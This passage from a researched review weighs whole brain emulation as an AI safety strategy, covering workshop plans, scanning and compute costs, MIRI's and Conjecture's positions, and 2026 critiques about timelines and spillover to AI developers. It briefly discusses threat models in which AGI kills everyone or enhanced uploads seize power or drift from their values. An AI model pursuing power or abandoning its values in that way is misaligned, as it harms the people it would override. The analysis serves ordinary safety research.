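| Project | Aim | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of scanning methods | Find out which could collect enough data for an emulation | $5,000–50,000 | 4–6 months |
| Minimum emulation | Emulate a very simple neural system, then harder ones | $550,000 to about $1 million | Perhaps a year for a first demonstration |
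| Neural pretty-printer | Disguise an artificial network as brain tissue, then try to recover it from simulated scans | $750,000 | 6 months |
| Lo-fi mouse upload | Model one mouse from recordings of its whole life | About $10 million | Not given |
| Brain model with glia | Include the cells and signals that most models leave out | $3 million for a first attempt | 50 years for a complete model |

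The comparison of scanning methods won the participants' vote and $3,000 toward another meeting to write it. None of these projects would have produced a human emulation, and the last project's schedule was too slow for anyone who expected AGI within ten years. The organizers planned to publish a new roadmap in 2024.

### Lower-fidelity emulation

Some participants hoped to save time with "lo-fi" uploads, which would reproduce an individual's behavior without an accurate model of every neuron. The mouse project would have worked roughly as follows:

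1. Researchers record video and sound throughout a mouse's life.
2. They train an artificial neural network to behave as the mouse does, using general knowledge of how mouse brains are wired to narrow down the possible networks.
3. They give the mouse new tasks and check whether the model reacts in the same way.
4. They map the mouse's connectome and compare it with the model.

The group's estimate of $10 million looks much too low if it includes the connectome, since even Schons's optimistic estimate for mapping one mouse brain is $100 million. Without that check, the model might imitate the mouse but work little like its brain, as with the language model trained on a diary.

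Lower-fidelity emulation of a human saves time but gives up much of the reason for trusting an emulation, which is a safety problem. The dialogue's organizer asked about training a giant transformer to predict a person's neural activity instead of text. Thiergart thought this might be feasible with a model about the size of GPT-4 or its successor, if anyone could collect enough good brain data. But she worried that the system might be powerful, match human outputs while working quite differently inside, and behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant thought imitating brain activity was only a little better than imitating words. With a model built from the brain's physical structure, people could use the mechanism to work out its response to a new situation, whereas a model trained on examples would have to extrapolate.

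### Dalrymple's plan

At the workshop, Dalrymple presented what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might, with unlimited funding, produce human uploads before 2040.

Dalrymple first argued that a scan could ignore most of what is inside a cell but would have to record the proteins in its membranes. People can react in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals can't diffuse far in that time, though they can cross the tiny gap at a synapse, so the other fast signals must be electrical. In brain tissue, voltage differences exist only across membranes, and the proteins there determine how each part of a neuron responds. Dalrymple guessed that at least dozens of kinds of protein matter, and he wanted to know how densely each is packed throughout the brain.

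The plan has five main steps:

1. Technicians slice a preserved brain and use expansion microscopy to swell the slices to 11 times their original size in every direction.
2. They attach fluorescent tags to the membrane proteins and photograph the tissue with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer at a time.
3. Other researchers stimulate and record living human neurons, in slices of brain and in organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory), and then scan the same tissue.
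4. They train a machine learning system to predict the recorded activity from the scans.
5. They use the trained system to turn the scan of the whole brain into equations that a computer can run.

The third and fourth steps are close to what Kording and colleagues proposed in 2026.

During the dialogue, the organizer asked Dalrymple to show how he had calculated the cost. A brain of 1,400 cubic centimeters, expanded elevenfold in each direction, fills about 1.9 cubic meters. Dalrymple compared imaging that volume in ten years with light-sheet microscopes and with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Each of a synchrotron's beamlines can serve a separate experiment.

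| | Light-sheet microscopes | Synchrotron beamlines |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed by one instrument | 6 million years | 3,000 years |
| Instruments needed to finish in 10 years | 600,000 | 300 |
| Price of each | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $3 billion |

The synchrotron figures depend on imaging becoming ten times faster than it was in 2023. Logan Collins, who had presented the X-ray method at the workshop, thought one beamline could scan a brain in about a year. He assumed the tissue would expand only fourfold, which makes the volume to scan about 21 times smaller, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Dalrymple suspected that Collins was too optimistic about combining several possible improvements.

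A participant hoped that mass production would make the microscopes much cheaper. Suppose the price falls by 20 percent each time the number produced doubles. Counting from the first microscope, reaching 600,000 takes about 19 doublings, and the last ones would cost 1.4 percent as much as the first. If manufacturers have already made 1,000, only about nine doublings remain, and the price would fall to 13 percent of its current level.

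The organizer estimated that the whole project would take 15 years and cost about $500 billion. Fifteen years was a long time by the standards of people worried about AI. MIRI (2024) reported that its researchers' median estimate in the fall of 2023 was nine years until AGI. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each year until it arrived, that median would imply a 31 percent chance that it would take more than 15 years. With a median of five years, Thiergart's estimate for dangerous AI, the chance would be only 12.5 percent. The project would have these chances of finishing in time only if it started immediately and stayed on schedule.

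### Protein tags, memory and running costs

Dalrymple thought that if the plan failed, the most likely reason would be that researchers couldn't tag enough kinds of protein. Fluorescent tags come in a limited number of colors, so distinguishing dozens of proteins would require some kind of barcode. He admitted that chemistry was his weakness, but suggested repeatedly washing out one set of tags and applying another, or joining several colored molecules into one multicolored tag. Repeated washing might damage the tissue. He gave about a 70 percent chance that membrane proteins would be an obstacle.

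X-rays can't tell many tags apart, so the much cheaper synchrotron would work only if researchers could infer the proteins in cells and synapses from their shapes. They could test this by tagging proteins in samples from every part of the brain and learning to predict them from shape. If the predictions were good, they could scan the rest of the brain with X-rays. But the synchrotron approach would still require working barcodes for this test.

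Another participant was more worried that researchers wouldn't be able to tell why an emulation had failed. The mistake could be in the experiment, the scan or the model, or the brain could depend on something that nobody had measured. Researchers might then keep adjusting the model until it fitted the data for the wrong reasons. Dalrymple answered that organoids were small enough to record in full while alive and then scan, which would allow many quick tests. The organizer pointed out that an organoid doesn't do anything, whereas researchers could test whether an uploaded worm remembered where to find food.

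Thiergart doubted that speed justified ignoring glia, since they can change how well neurons conduct signals. Dalrymple put the chance that glia would be an obstacle at about 30 percent. He expected much of what they do to also depend on membrane proteins, which his scan would already record.

Several readers made a stronger version of this objection. They said Dalrymple's argument from fast reactions covers only fast thinking, but research takes months, during which people learn. One reader added that some learning in the roundworm takes hours and depends on proteins inside the neurons, and that the plan would ignore those proteins. Dalrymple agreed that an upload made by any method he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form new memories. He said Yudkowsky thought this would make uploads useless for reducing the risk from AI.

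Dalrymple was less sure. An upload without memory might still be useful if researchers could divide a hard problem into many parts, each short enough to solve from scratch. The organizer imagined uploading a mathematics champion just before an exam and guessed that the upload would do about as well as the original. A reader replied that the champion had done most of the important learning in the months before the exam. The case for such uploads is weaker now that AI can do mathematical research.

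Running an upload could also be very expensive. A skeptical reader started with the hardware needed to run GPT-4, four graphics chips costing about $100,000 in all, and multiplied it by:

- 1,000 because a brain has more synapses than the model has adjustable values
- 2 for differences between synapses, and another 2 for their complexity
- 5 for continuous learning
- 10 for delays in moving data between chips
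- 1.5 for a simulated body and surroundings

The product is 300,000, so the computer for a single upload would cost $30 billion. Someone else pointed out that the first factor should be between 100 and 200, and the skeptic agreed that the original figure was ten times too high. The computer would still cost about $3 billion, enough to employ many biological researchers.

Another reader replied that the brain may use dozens of neurons for a calculation that a computer could do in one step. But replacing the neurons safely would require a deep understanding of what they do, and the skeptic thought that every simplification would make the result less like an upload and more like a nonhuman AI. This is a problem for the whole strategy, because people wanted uploads so that they could trust a mind without first having to understand it.

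A further comment used the computing estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. If all the world's computers could perform 10²² operations a second, they could run fewer than 10,000 emulations at the level of spiking neurons, or 1,000 if the roadmap's apparent mistake at that level is corrected. At the more detailed level of electrophysiology, they could run one, and only 100 if the world's computing power increased a hundredfold.

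Readers also disagreed about whether faster researchers would be enough. One expected that a community of ordinary researchers given a hundred years would settle on a plausible but wrong solution and kill everyone. He or she thought uploading might still help because people could upgrade the uploads, but then the result would depend on whether the upgraded minds kept their values, a risk Bostrom had warned about.

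Dalrymple said he would spend a $1 billion budget on protein barcodes, a beamline for brain imaging, organoids, machine learning and finishing the roundworm upload, among other things. But he wasn't pursuing uploading himself, partly because he didn't think it would save the world even if the uploads could learn. He was working on a different safety plan at ARIA, a British government research agency.

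### Halting AI and making people smarter

Yudkowsky and MIRI don't expect an emulation project to win a race against AI companies. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would concentrate on policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It mentioned emulation in the footnotes, as something people could do during the halt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, believed humanity shouldn't attempt to align superintelligence at its current level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence, "e.g., via uploading", and leave the problem to the resulting smarter people.

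Soares had also suggested that researchers give up de novo AGI and pursue emulation or other kinds of enhancement instead. He argued that regulators would find it very hard to tell when de novo AI had become safe enough to continue. Emulation seemed to him much less risky, and it would be clearer whether a project had succeeded.

Emulation has since become less prominent in MIRI's public case. MIRI (2025) described its work that year as centering on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare today's safety researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly believed they had learned to make gold. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might tell a real solution from one that only sounds good. Such people would probably need years or decades to solve the problem, so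 Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the AI race must stop first.

The enhancement Yudkowsky and Soares discuss there is biological. A companion page for researchers and funders, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, groups its reading on particular methods under genetic changes to future children and enhancement of living adults through gene editing or brain–computer interfaces. It has no heading for emulation. Yudkowsky and Soares say they want people to investigate several alternatives to AI, so the omission isn't a rejection. Still, uploading was MIRI's example of enhancement in 2024, and it now has no visible place in MIRI's appeal for help.

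Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for trusting enhanced people apply less well to uploads. They point out that modestly smarter people would have nearly the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and wouldn't have to keep their minds intact while growing into superintelligences. In 1999, Yudkowsky feared that uploads would go insane in that situation, and he already preferred enhancing living brains. He and Soares also accept that enhanced people might try to seize power, but think slow enhancement and well-designed institutions could keep the danger manageable. Uploads could be harder to restrain. In a LessWrong discussion titled *A world of competing human emulations*, one participant argued that large differences in power have always led to abuse, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever.

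Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, has developed the biological case further. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) describes Yudkowsky as treating human intelligence amplification (HIA) as a main way, or the main way, out of the danger once people have delayed AGI for a while. Benson-Tilsen also helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 funding round on "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment", which was due to give away $2–4 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). In a post inviting applications, *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026), he said he was "pretty skeptical" of brain emulation, partly because it is difficult but mainly because it is dangerous. He would want to support it only if someone changed his mind about its safety.

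He prefers to help parents choose their future children's genes, using variants that studies have linked to intelligence. He describes this as copying nature's work, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain produces intelligence. Hanson had recommended emulation for much the same reason.

Genetic selection isn't obviously faster than emulation. Children born in 2030 would turn 20 in 2050, and would then have to learn the subject. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. A halt long enough for one method might therefore be long enough for the other, so the choice between them depends largely on which is safer and more likely to work.

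### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

In February 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture announced a research program called cognitive emulation, or "CoEm", a name easily confused with brain emulation. The company wanted to build AI that reasons in steps people can recognize, and that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* says the company had no interest in simulating neurons or physically emulating brains. By the definitions used for brain emulation, a CoEm is a de novo AI.

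For example, a company that wanted an AI to review contracts could train one large network to go straight from the contract to a verdict, without knowing how the network reaches it. A CoEm would divide the task much as a lawyer might, into finding the relevant clauses, comparing them with the law and listing the risks. Developers could use a neural network for one of those steps, but they would track which parts they didn't understand and try to have as few as possible. Ideally, a CoEm could replace a human worker without much change in how the organization behaved.

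The two kinds of emulation also have different safety arguments. People might trust an upload because they trust the copying process, even though the finished program is as hard to understand as a brain. Conjecture wanted a program that people could understand and therefore trust, with abilities they could keep within the human range. Such systems could help solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

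Conjecture kept most technical details secret because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, so outsiders had little to evaluate. It admitted that its approach would be slower and compared CoEms to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed extensive specialized human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which taught itself. A commenter questioned whether people know how to keep human-level systems safe, since they have trouble doing so with corporations. On a later page about the program, Conjecture describes building AI from components, using language models sparingly and automating real business processes. That work could be useful, but it doesn't show that the method can match the abilities of the systems it was supposed to replace.

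### Funders and companies

The Foresight Institute has continued to fund lower-fidelity emulation. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* invites proposals for "lo-fi brain emulations", brain–computer interfaces and AI models that resemble brains. But according to a notice on the page, the program is changing its focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its next round. One project that Foresight lists as funded aims to develop a "Turing test for cloning of biological organisms", based on detailed models of their behavior. Foresight's *AI-first science*, a call for proposals in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology, also seeks work on lo-fi emulation and cheaper connectomes.

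Eon Systems, the startup behind the disputed fly upload, is the clearest example of a company that connects emulation with superintelligence. Its web page is titled *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, which leaves open whether emulations would come first. Eon says it has scanned 1.81 cubic millimeters of mouse brain in enough detail to see synapses, at a hundredth of the usual cost, and is now scanning a cubic millimeter a month. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimeters, so scanning a whole one would take about 40 years at that rate, and scanning a human brain would take more than 100,000 years. Eon says the rate is increasing, but scanning is only the first step toward emulating a brain.

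The Carboncopies Foundation, which has nearly 100 people on its international team, mainly gives other reasons for its work. Its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), says emulation would improve neuroscience and medicine, and might one day preserve people's minds when their brains fail. It also says nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The foundation's largest project is a contest built on the same principle as the neural pretty-printer from the 2023 workshop. Carboncopies generates artificial brain tissue with a hidden function, produces simulated scans and recordings of it, and asks researchers to recover the function. A method that fails on artificial tissue, where the right answer is known, is unlikely to work on a human brain, though success would not guarantee that it works on real tissue.

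## Two arguments of 2026 against funding emulation for AI safety

People who proposed emulation projects after 2023 hoped to run sped-up copies of trusted researchers before superintelligence arrived. In 2026, two critics argued against this plan. One thought emulation would come too late and cost too much to make a difference. The other thought a true emulation would help enormously, but that research toward it would help AI developers first.

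### At least a year behind AGI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* appeared on LessWrong in April 2026 under the name djbinder. It considers only whether emulation could reduce risk while people are first building AGI and superintelligence, not its longer-term uses. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped with many of the calculations and much of the writing. In a note to readers, djbinder said that the ideas were the author's own and that humans had extensively edited the main text, but that Claude wrote most of the appendices. The estimates of computing cost and of how much emulation research would speed up AI rest on those appendices.

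djbinder expected AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. For emulation, the memo relies on the dates that Schons gave in Asimov Press, which start in the late 2040s. Even those dates seemed to djbinder to describe something less than a useful emulation. If the synapses in an emulation can't change, its behavior may stay plausible for only seconds or minutes.

Emulation would therefore have to come after AGI, and djbinder tried to work out how long after. Suppose AGI arrives tomorrow and does all the thinking and programming almost instantly. The work with living tissue and microscopes would still take time:

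| Step | Time | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on mice | 2–4 months | Researchers must scan and emulate a mouse, check its behavior and correct mistakes |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Technicians must prepare and image the tissue |

The steps have to happen mostly in this order, because a mouse emulation needs good neuron models and nobody would want to destroy a person's brain before the method had worked on a mouse. Together they take 7 to 20 months. djbinder put the minimum at about six months, which would require some of the steps to overlap, and thought more than a year was more realistic.

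djbinder's estimate for scanning a human brain may be too optimistic. It calls for 16,000 microscopes running for one year, at a cost of about $4 billion. Dalrymple's estimate for the same general method was 600,000 microscopes running for ten years, at a cost of $120 billion. djbinder's figure assumes that someone will combine the best current way of preparing tissue with faster optics that can't yet resolve enough detail. The microscopes that now resolve this detail take 56 times as long, so the scan would require 900,000 microscope-years. Finishing in four months would then take 2.7 million microscopes instead of 48,000.

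The rules for how neurons change over hours and days are harder to learn than the rules for how they respond immediately. Researchers would have to grow neurons, stimulate them, and then destroy them to see what had changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements might cost $5–10 billion. djbinder didn't know how many an emulation would need. Antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences affect learning or emotion by altering the chemistry inside cells. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore seem like the original person at first but gradually become like someone who had taken a strong drug for months. djbinder thought it quite possible that uploading a trusted researcher would produce someone effectively drunk or insane.

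### Twenty thousand chips for one person

The computing estimate starts with the more realistic of two human brain models in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Running that model at normal speed takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ of the necessary operations a second, so the model would need about 209,000 chips.

Most of that computation is wasted. The program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it. After this change and some others, memory rather than computing speed determines how many chips the emulation needs, because the computer must store the state of all 170 trillion synapses even while they are inactive. With the extra information needed for learning, this comes to about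 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs roughly 40,000 of them.

djbinder gave a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as the central estimate. At $2 an hour for each chip, one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or $40,000 in the central case. The central figure assumes that developers can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. Weak synapses might matter a great deal to a person's memories or character. Someone who wanted a faithful copy should probably use the high end of the range.

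The emulation also couldn't run much faster than a person. The program calculates the state of the brain in steps of 100 microseconds, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds to compute each step. If the emulation uses 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves about 9 for exchanging signals. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds per step, too little even to update the neurons.

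Dividing the brain among more chips would shorten each step but raise the cost. At 100 times human speed, a step would last only about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. This limit on speed greatly weakens Salamon's case for emulation as a source of extra time. Her team's four-year lead gave it 4,000 subjective years to work on safety at a thousand times human speed, but would give it only 20 at five times. The limit comes from current chips and networks, so it applies mainly to the first emulations. Later ones might run on hardware designed for them.

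At five times human speed, $40,000 buys five hours of a person's thought at $8,000 an hour, close to the Metaculus median of $7,620. djbinder compared this price with that of a senior professional, who costs $200 an hour. The emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive, depending on its speed. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. According to the hardware forecast djbinder used, even if emulation worked at the end of 2026, 1 percent of the world's AI chips could run only about 20 emulated people.

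Developers might reduce the cost by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. djbinder thought this could work for predicting the next few seconds of a person's behavior, but was much less confident that a network could learn how someone's beliefs would develop over months or years. To collect training examples of that development, developers might have to make an emulated person live through those years, which could be seriously unethical.

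djbinder concluded that emulations would be useful only for work that specifically required a human, and doubted that safety research was such work. One reason was that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have spent far more effort on testing and aligning it. The point about visibility is weak, because the developers of an emulation could also record every simulated neuron. The rest of the argument assumes that alignment research will succeed well enough to produce trustworthy AI. Most people who wanted emulations wanted them because they doubted this.

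### The value of a hundred million dollars

If AI companies kept competing freely, djbinder saw no role for emulation. The most favorable scenario was one in which countries recognized the danger after AGI arrived, stopped further development, and used the AI they already had to build emulations. The memo estimates what $100 million spent before AGI would contribute in that case:

1. **Time saved.** If AGI arrives in five years, the whole field's work until then might shorten the later effort by one month. The $100 million would be about 30 percent of the field's spending, so it would save 0.3 months, or nine days. The figure is 0.25 months if AGI is three years away, 0.3 if it is ten years away and 0.1 if it is twenty.
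2. **Chance that the time matters.** Saving nine days helps only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. djbinder put this at 0.3 percent.
3. **Chance of the scenario.** There is a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful in principle and, if so, a 10 percent chance that countries can agree on a moratorium. Together these give 1 percent.
4. **Benefit.** In that scenario, having emulations in time lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

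The second step uses a simple model. Let *h* be the chance each month that the moratorium collapses, *T* the number of months it takes to build emulations, and Δ the number of months saved. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is approximately

*h* × Δ × *e*^(−*hT*).

If the rate of collapse *h* is very low, the moratorium will probably last long enough anyway. If it is very high, the moratorium will probably collapse long before anyone has an emulation. The saved time is most likely to matter when *h* = 1/*T*. The chance is then Δ/(*eT*), or about 0.9 percent with Δ = 0.3 and *T* = 12. djbinder used a third of that because the real rate probably won't be exactly 1/*T*.

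Multiplying these gives 0.003 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points. So $100 million would reduce risk by 0.03 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or 0.3 per billion dollars. djbinder expected smaller grants to do more per dollar, and estimated 1.5 basis points per billion for a $10 million grant, which might be worthwhile, but only 0.05 for a $1 billion grant.

djbinder called this framework deliberately very stylized, and the answer depends heavily on several guesses. The nine days are especially questionable. They assume that nobody can usefully study the slower changes in neurons before AGI, though elsewhere djbinder said only that it was unclear how much progress people could make. Neurons take one to three months to mature whether people or AGI will study them. If a project had already grown, stimulated and scanned one of the necessary batches, AGI might be able to skip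 up to three months of work. The benefit would then be ten times as large.

| Change to djbinder's estimate | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| The moratorium's rate of collapse makes speed most valuable | 0.9 |
| Emulations have a 50% chance of being useful in principle | 1.5 |
| The $100 million saves 3 months | 3 |
| It saves 3 months, and emulations have a 50% chance of being useful | 15 |

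The estimate also assumes that the moratorium begins after AGI, so that AI can do most of the research. MIRI wants the halt to begin earlier. Emulation might then take 20 years instead of one, and $100 million might save a year instead of nine days. The formula's highest value depends only on the fraction of the work that the money saves, which rises from 2.5% to 5%, so the benefit only doubles, to 0.6 basis points per billion dollars. Reaching that value would also require a moratorium stable enough to last about 20 years on average.

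### What a partial emulation could give AI developers

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had said he was skeptical of emulation when he invited grant applications. He explained why in the 2026 essay that presents spillover as a dilemma, which he posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He defined a true emulation as a program that behaves as a human would even over long periods. He thought an emulated person could make themselves more intelligent and then perhaps prevent AGI from killing everyone. They might damage their own values in the process or be corrupted by power, but he considered this risk well worth taking because he thought AGI would most likely wipe out humanity.

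Benson-Tilsen objected to the research that would have to come before emulation. He thought that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be wonderful, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be quite bad. Most projects that made progress would stop somewhere in that range. Participants in the Singularity Institute's 2011 workshop had already worried that neuromorphic AI might arrive first. Benson-Tilsen tried to show that even a project meant only to copy a person could hardly avoid helping AI developers along the way.

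A *partial brain emulation*, in his sense, reproduces some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a whole person, and it might not speak or think. A model that accurately predicted how one neuron would change over several weeks could qualify. He also applied the term to the methods that would let others build such models.

He expected partial emulations to come first because some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others. Researchers can reach the surface of the cortex more easily than deeper regions, and can measure a response that takes milliseconds more easily than a change that takes days. Emulation also requires many different kinds of data and models, and he thought it very unlikely that they would all arrive together. Progress could in theory be sudden, for example if engineers spent years building a scanner that produced nothing until it was finished and then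 produced all the necessary data at once.

Suppose a careful project emulated a mouse before attempting a human. The mouse would be harmless, but another group could copy its cortex, make the copy many times larger and train it as an AI. One reader of the essay doubted this was so dangerous and thought even a superintelligent emulated chimpanzee would probably be better aligned than a language model. Benson-Tilsen replied that the danger was that AI developers could keep the parts that made the chimpanzee capable and train the rest for whatever they wanted.

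The same reader argued that spillover no longer mattered, because AI companies were already making rapid progress without neuroscience, and either governments would ban AI research or the companies would build superintelligence anyway. Thiergart and the organizer of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* had suggested something similar about short timelines. Benson-Tilsen answered that the plan works only if an emulation can do something important that the AI of the time can't, such as quickly improving its own intelligence. If so, the project would be the first to put that ability into a computer. A ban on AI research wouldn't remove this problem, because emulation research could still produce the discoveries the ban was meant to prevent.

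This answer is good if emulations are valuable because they are more capable than AI, but weaker if people want them mainly because they are trustworthy. An emulated researcher who was less capable than the best AI might still be useful for checking its work, and AI developers might learn little they needed from the research that produced her.

He considered two ways for a project to keep its discoveries from AI developers. It could work in secret, but he doubted that such a large and difficult project could reach a human emulation without leaks. It could also try to copy the brain without understanding any of it. But he thought the project would still have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, and that a tool that can copy a whole cortex can also copy part of one.

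### Filling the gaps with machine learning

A project that couldn't measure some part of the brain might train a neural network to fill the gap. Benson-Tilsen thought this would make the result more capable but less human.

For example, a scan might show how a woman's neurons are connected and how they respond to signals, but not how her synapses change with experience. Developers could try many artificial learning rules and keep whichever best helped the emulation learn chess, mathematics and programming. Many rules might pass these tests, but far fewer would change her feelings about a friend's betrayal as her own brain would have. The developers can easily check whether the emulation solved an equation, but they have no record of how the woman would have felt six months after the betrayal.

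The emulation might therefore behave just like the woman for 30 seconds and then slowly become someone else. As it learned, more of its mind would come from the artificial rule and less from the scan. People would have reason to trust it at first, but less every day. It might also become very good at its work, since the developers chose the rule for that purpose. They would have shown AI companies how to combine useful parts of a brain with ordinary machine learning.

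Developers could build emulations that don't learn, which is what Dalrymple expected of his uploads. Benson-Tilsen thought an emulated person who could function for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model. Another reader suggested organizing many short-lived copies into a group, with one copy giving jobs to others and judging their work. Benson-Tilsen doubted this would work with copies that lasted 2 or even 30 minutes, because they wouldn't have time to understand a hard problem or judge one another's answers. He thought it became somewhat plausible at 5 to 10 hours and that a month would probably be enough. But he guessed that an emulation able to function normally for six months would be about as hard to build as one that could do so indefinitely.

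Benson-Tilsen said that he had formed most of these opinions recently and was far from an expert in neuroscience. He listed several circumstances in which emulation research might be good after all:

- AI developers might find partial emulations much harder to use than he expected.
- An emulation that reproduced only the brain's electrical activity, without learning, might be useful and fairly easy to build.
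- Some research, especially on the wiring of the brain, might do more good than harm if it didn't try to uncover the brain's learning methods.
- Another group might already have discovered the dangerous methods but not yet have turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal.
- Certain combinations of beliefs about the wider situation could justify a crash project even if everything else in his argument was right.

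The fourth case was not entirely hypothetical. He pointed to Flourish, a company that had apparently raised $500 million, where one neuroscientist hoped to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Astera Neuro had a similar plan and similar funding. He didn't think the existence of these groups excused emulation research, since a determined emulation project might still find something they had missed.

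### Steven Byrnes on mapping innate drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agreed that a project to build human emulations would probably do harm. But he thought connectomics, one part of such a project, could be very good for safety. He had argued this in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes 2023), which Benson-Tilsen cited as a possible exception.

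According to Byrnes, the cortex and several other brain regions learn from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits that evolved for particular purposes. These circuits supply innate drives, such as hunger and probably the basis of compassion. In AI terms, the first group of regions learns how to get rewards, and the second determines what counts as a reward.

He wanted researchers to understand the innate drives long before they understood how the cortex learns. If they understood the cortex first, people could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms were working on the cortex and other learning regions, so he feared that the dangerous knowledge would come first.

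A connectome might help to change the order. In the cortex, it mostly shows what a particular animal has already learned, which reveals little about how the animal learns. Researchers also already have an enormous amount of information about the cortex, including very detailed maps of small pieces. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a great many specialized circuits that scientists have to study one at a time. During the 2026 discussion, Byrnes said that there were a few thousand relevant groups of neurons and that researchers carefully described about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map of all of them would help researchers choose which ones to study, though it wouldn't explain what they do.

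Byrnes also saw a connectome as a way of keeping emulation possible. He expected people to understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AI before they could emulate a person. If complete human connectomes existed by then, emulation might follow soon, and with secrecy and luck people might even have emulations for a few years before any other brain-like AGI existed. In 2023 he thought it reasonable to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s. By 2026 he was talking about 2040, or 2050 or later if money was short.

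Byrnes was much more pessimistic about copying a brain without understanding it, a hope he associated with Dalrymple and Hanson in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes 2023). He later gave the example of Pong, a very simple video game from 1972, which he said even the fastest modern computer can't run in real time by simulating the original machine's individual transistors. A programmer who understands the game can reproduce it easily. If brains are similar, people will have to learn how brains work before they can run one at a useful speed.

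Benson-Tilsen accepted that mapping connections was probably safer than other emulation research. But he thought that publishing a connectome would make partial emulations significantly easier to build, and that maps of human cortex might contain useful ideas that the mouse data lacked. He also doubted that anyone could identify the safe projects. Many researchers had promised that their work would help alignment much more than it helped AI companies, and he thought the results had been bad. He compared choosing a project to shopping at a used car lot, where one of the cars is probably a good deal but the buyer can't tell which. He said that, by the same standard, a theoretical paper he had coauthored a decade earlier probably shouldn't have been published.

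Byrnes thought this went too far. He would accept a small chance of speeding up AI in return for a good chance of learning something important about alignment. Companies don't need to know how compassion works to build AGI, so he expected nobody to find out in time unless safety researchers deliberately studied it. Benson-Tilsen replied that avoiding the central questions about intelligence probably made research safe but would also keep it from solving alignment.

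Much of their disagreement was about how soon AGI would arrive. Benson-Tilsen thought it was probably over 20 years away, and that an international treaty and strong social pressure could delay it considerably. He preferred to protect a long delay so that people could use it to make humans more intelligent. Byrnes thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. He also argued that a connectome would take so long to produce that even enhanced humans would benefit if others had started early. They agreed to end the discussion there.

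### One day of faster AI

The two critics of emulation funding disagree sharply about how much the research would speed up AGI. Benson-Tilsen considered this spillover the main reason not to fund it. In an appendix to the memo, djbinder estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. To get this figure, djbinder multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress (3 percent) by the fraction of relevant neuroscience that the money would pay for (7 percent), which gives 0.21 percent of a year.

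The 3 percent figure comes partly from a list of important advances in deep learning. Neuroscience directly contributed to two early ones, the idea of a neural network and the networks that first worked well on images. It had little or no influence on most of the others, including the transformer design behind language models. Research budgets also support a low figure, since those for relevant neuroscience are only about 2 percent of those for AI.

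The memo gives inconsistent figures for those neuroscience budgets. In one place it puts all basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion a year, but elsewhere it puts the relevant part alone at $1–2 billion and at $2–4 billion. Depending on which figure is right, the same method gives between about a quarter of a day and two days.

Benson-Tilsen also had the impression that few ideas had passed from neuroscience to AI, and he thought this was because neuroscience hadn't progressed very far. An average over decades in which nobody came close to emulating a brain is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody did. djbinder's high estimate allows for a 20 percent chance each decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years, but the $100 million gets only a tenth of the credit, in line with its share of spending. If an emulation project was unusually likely to make that discovery and deserved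 half the credit, the acceleration would be about 18 days.

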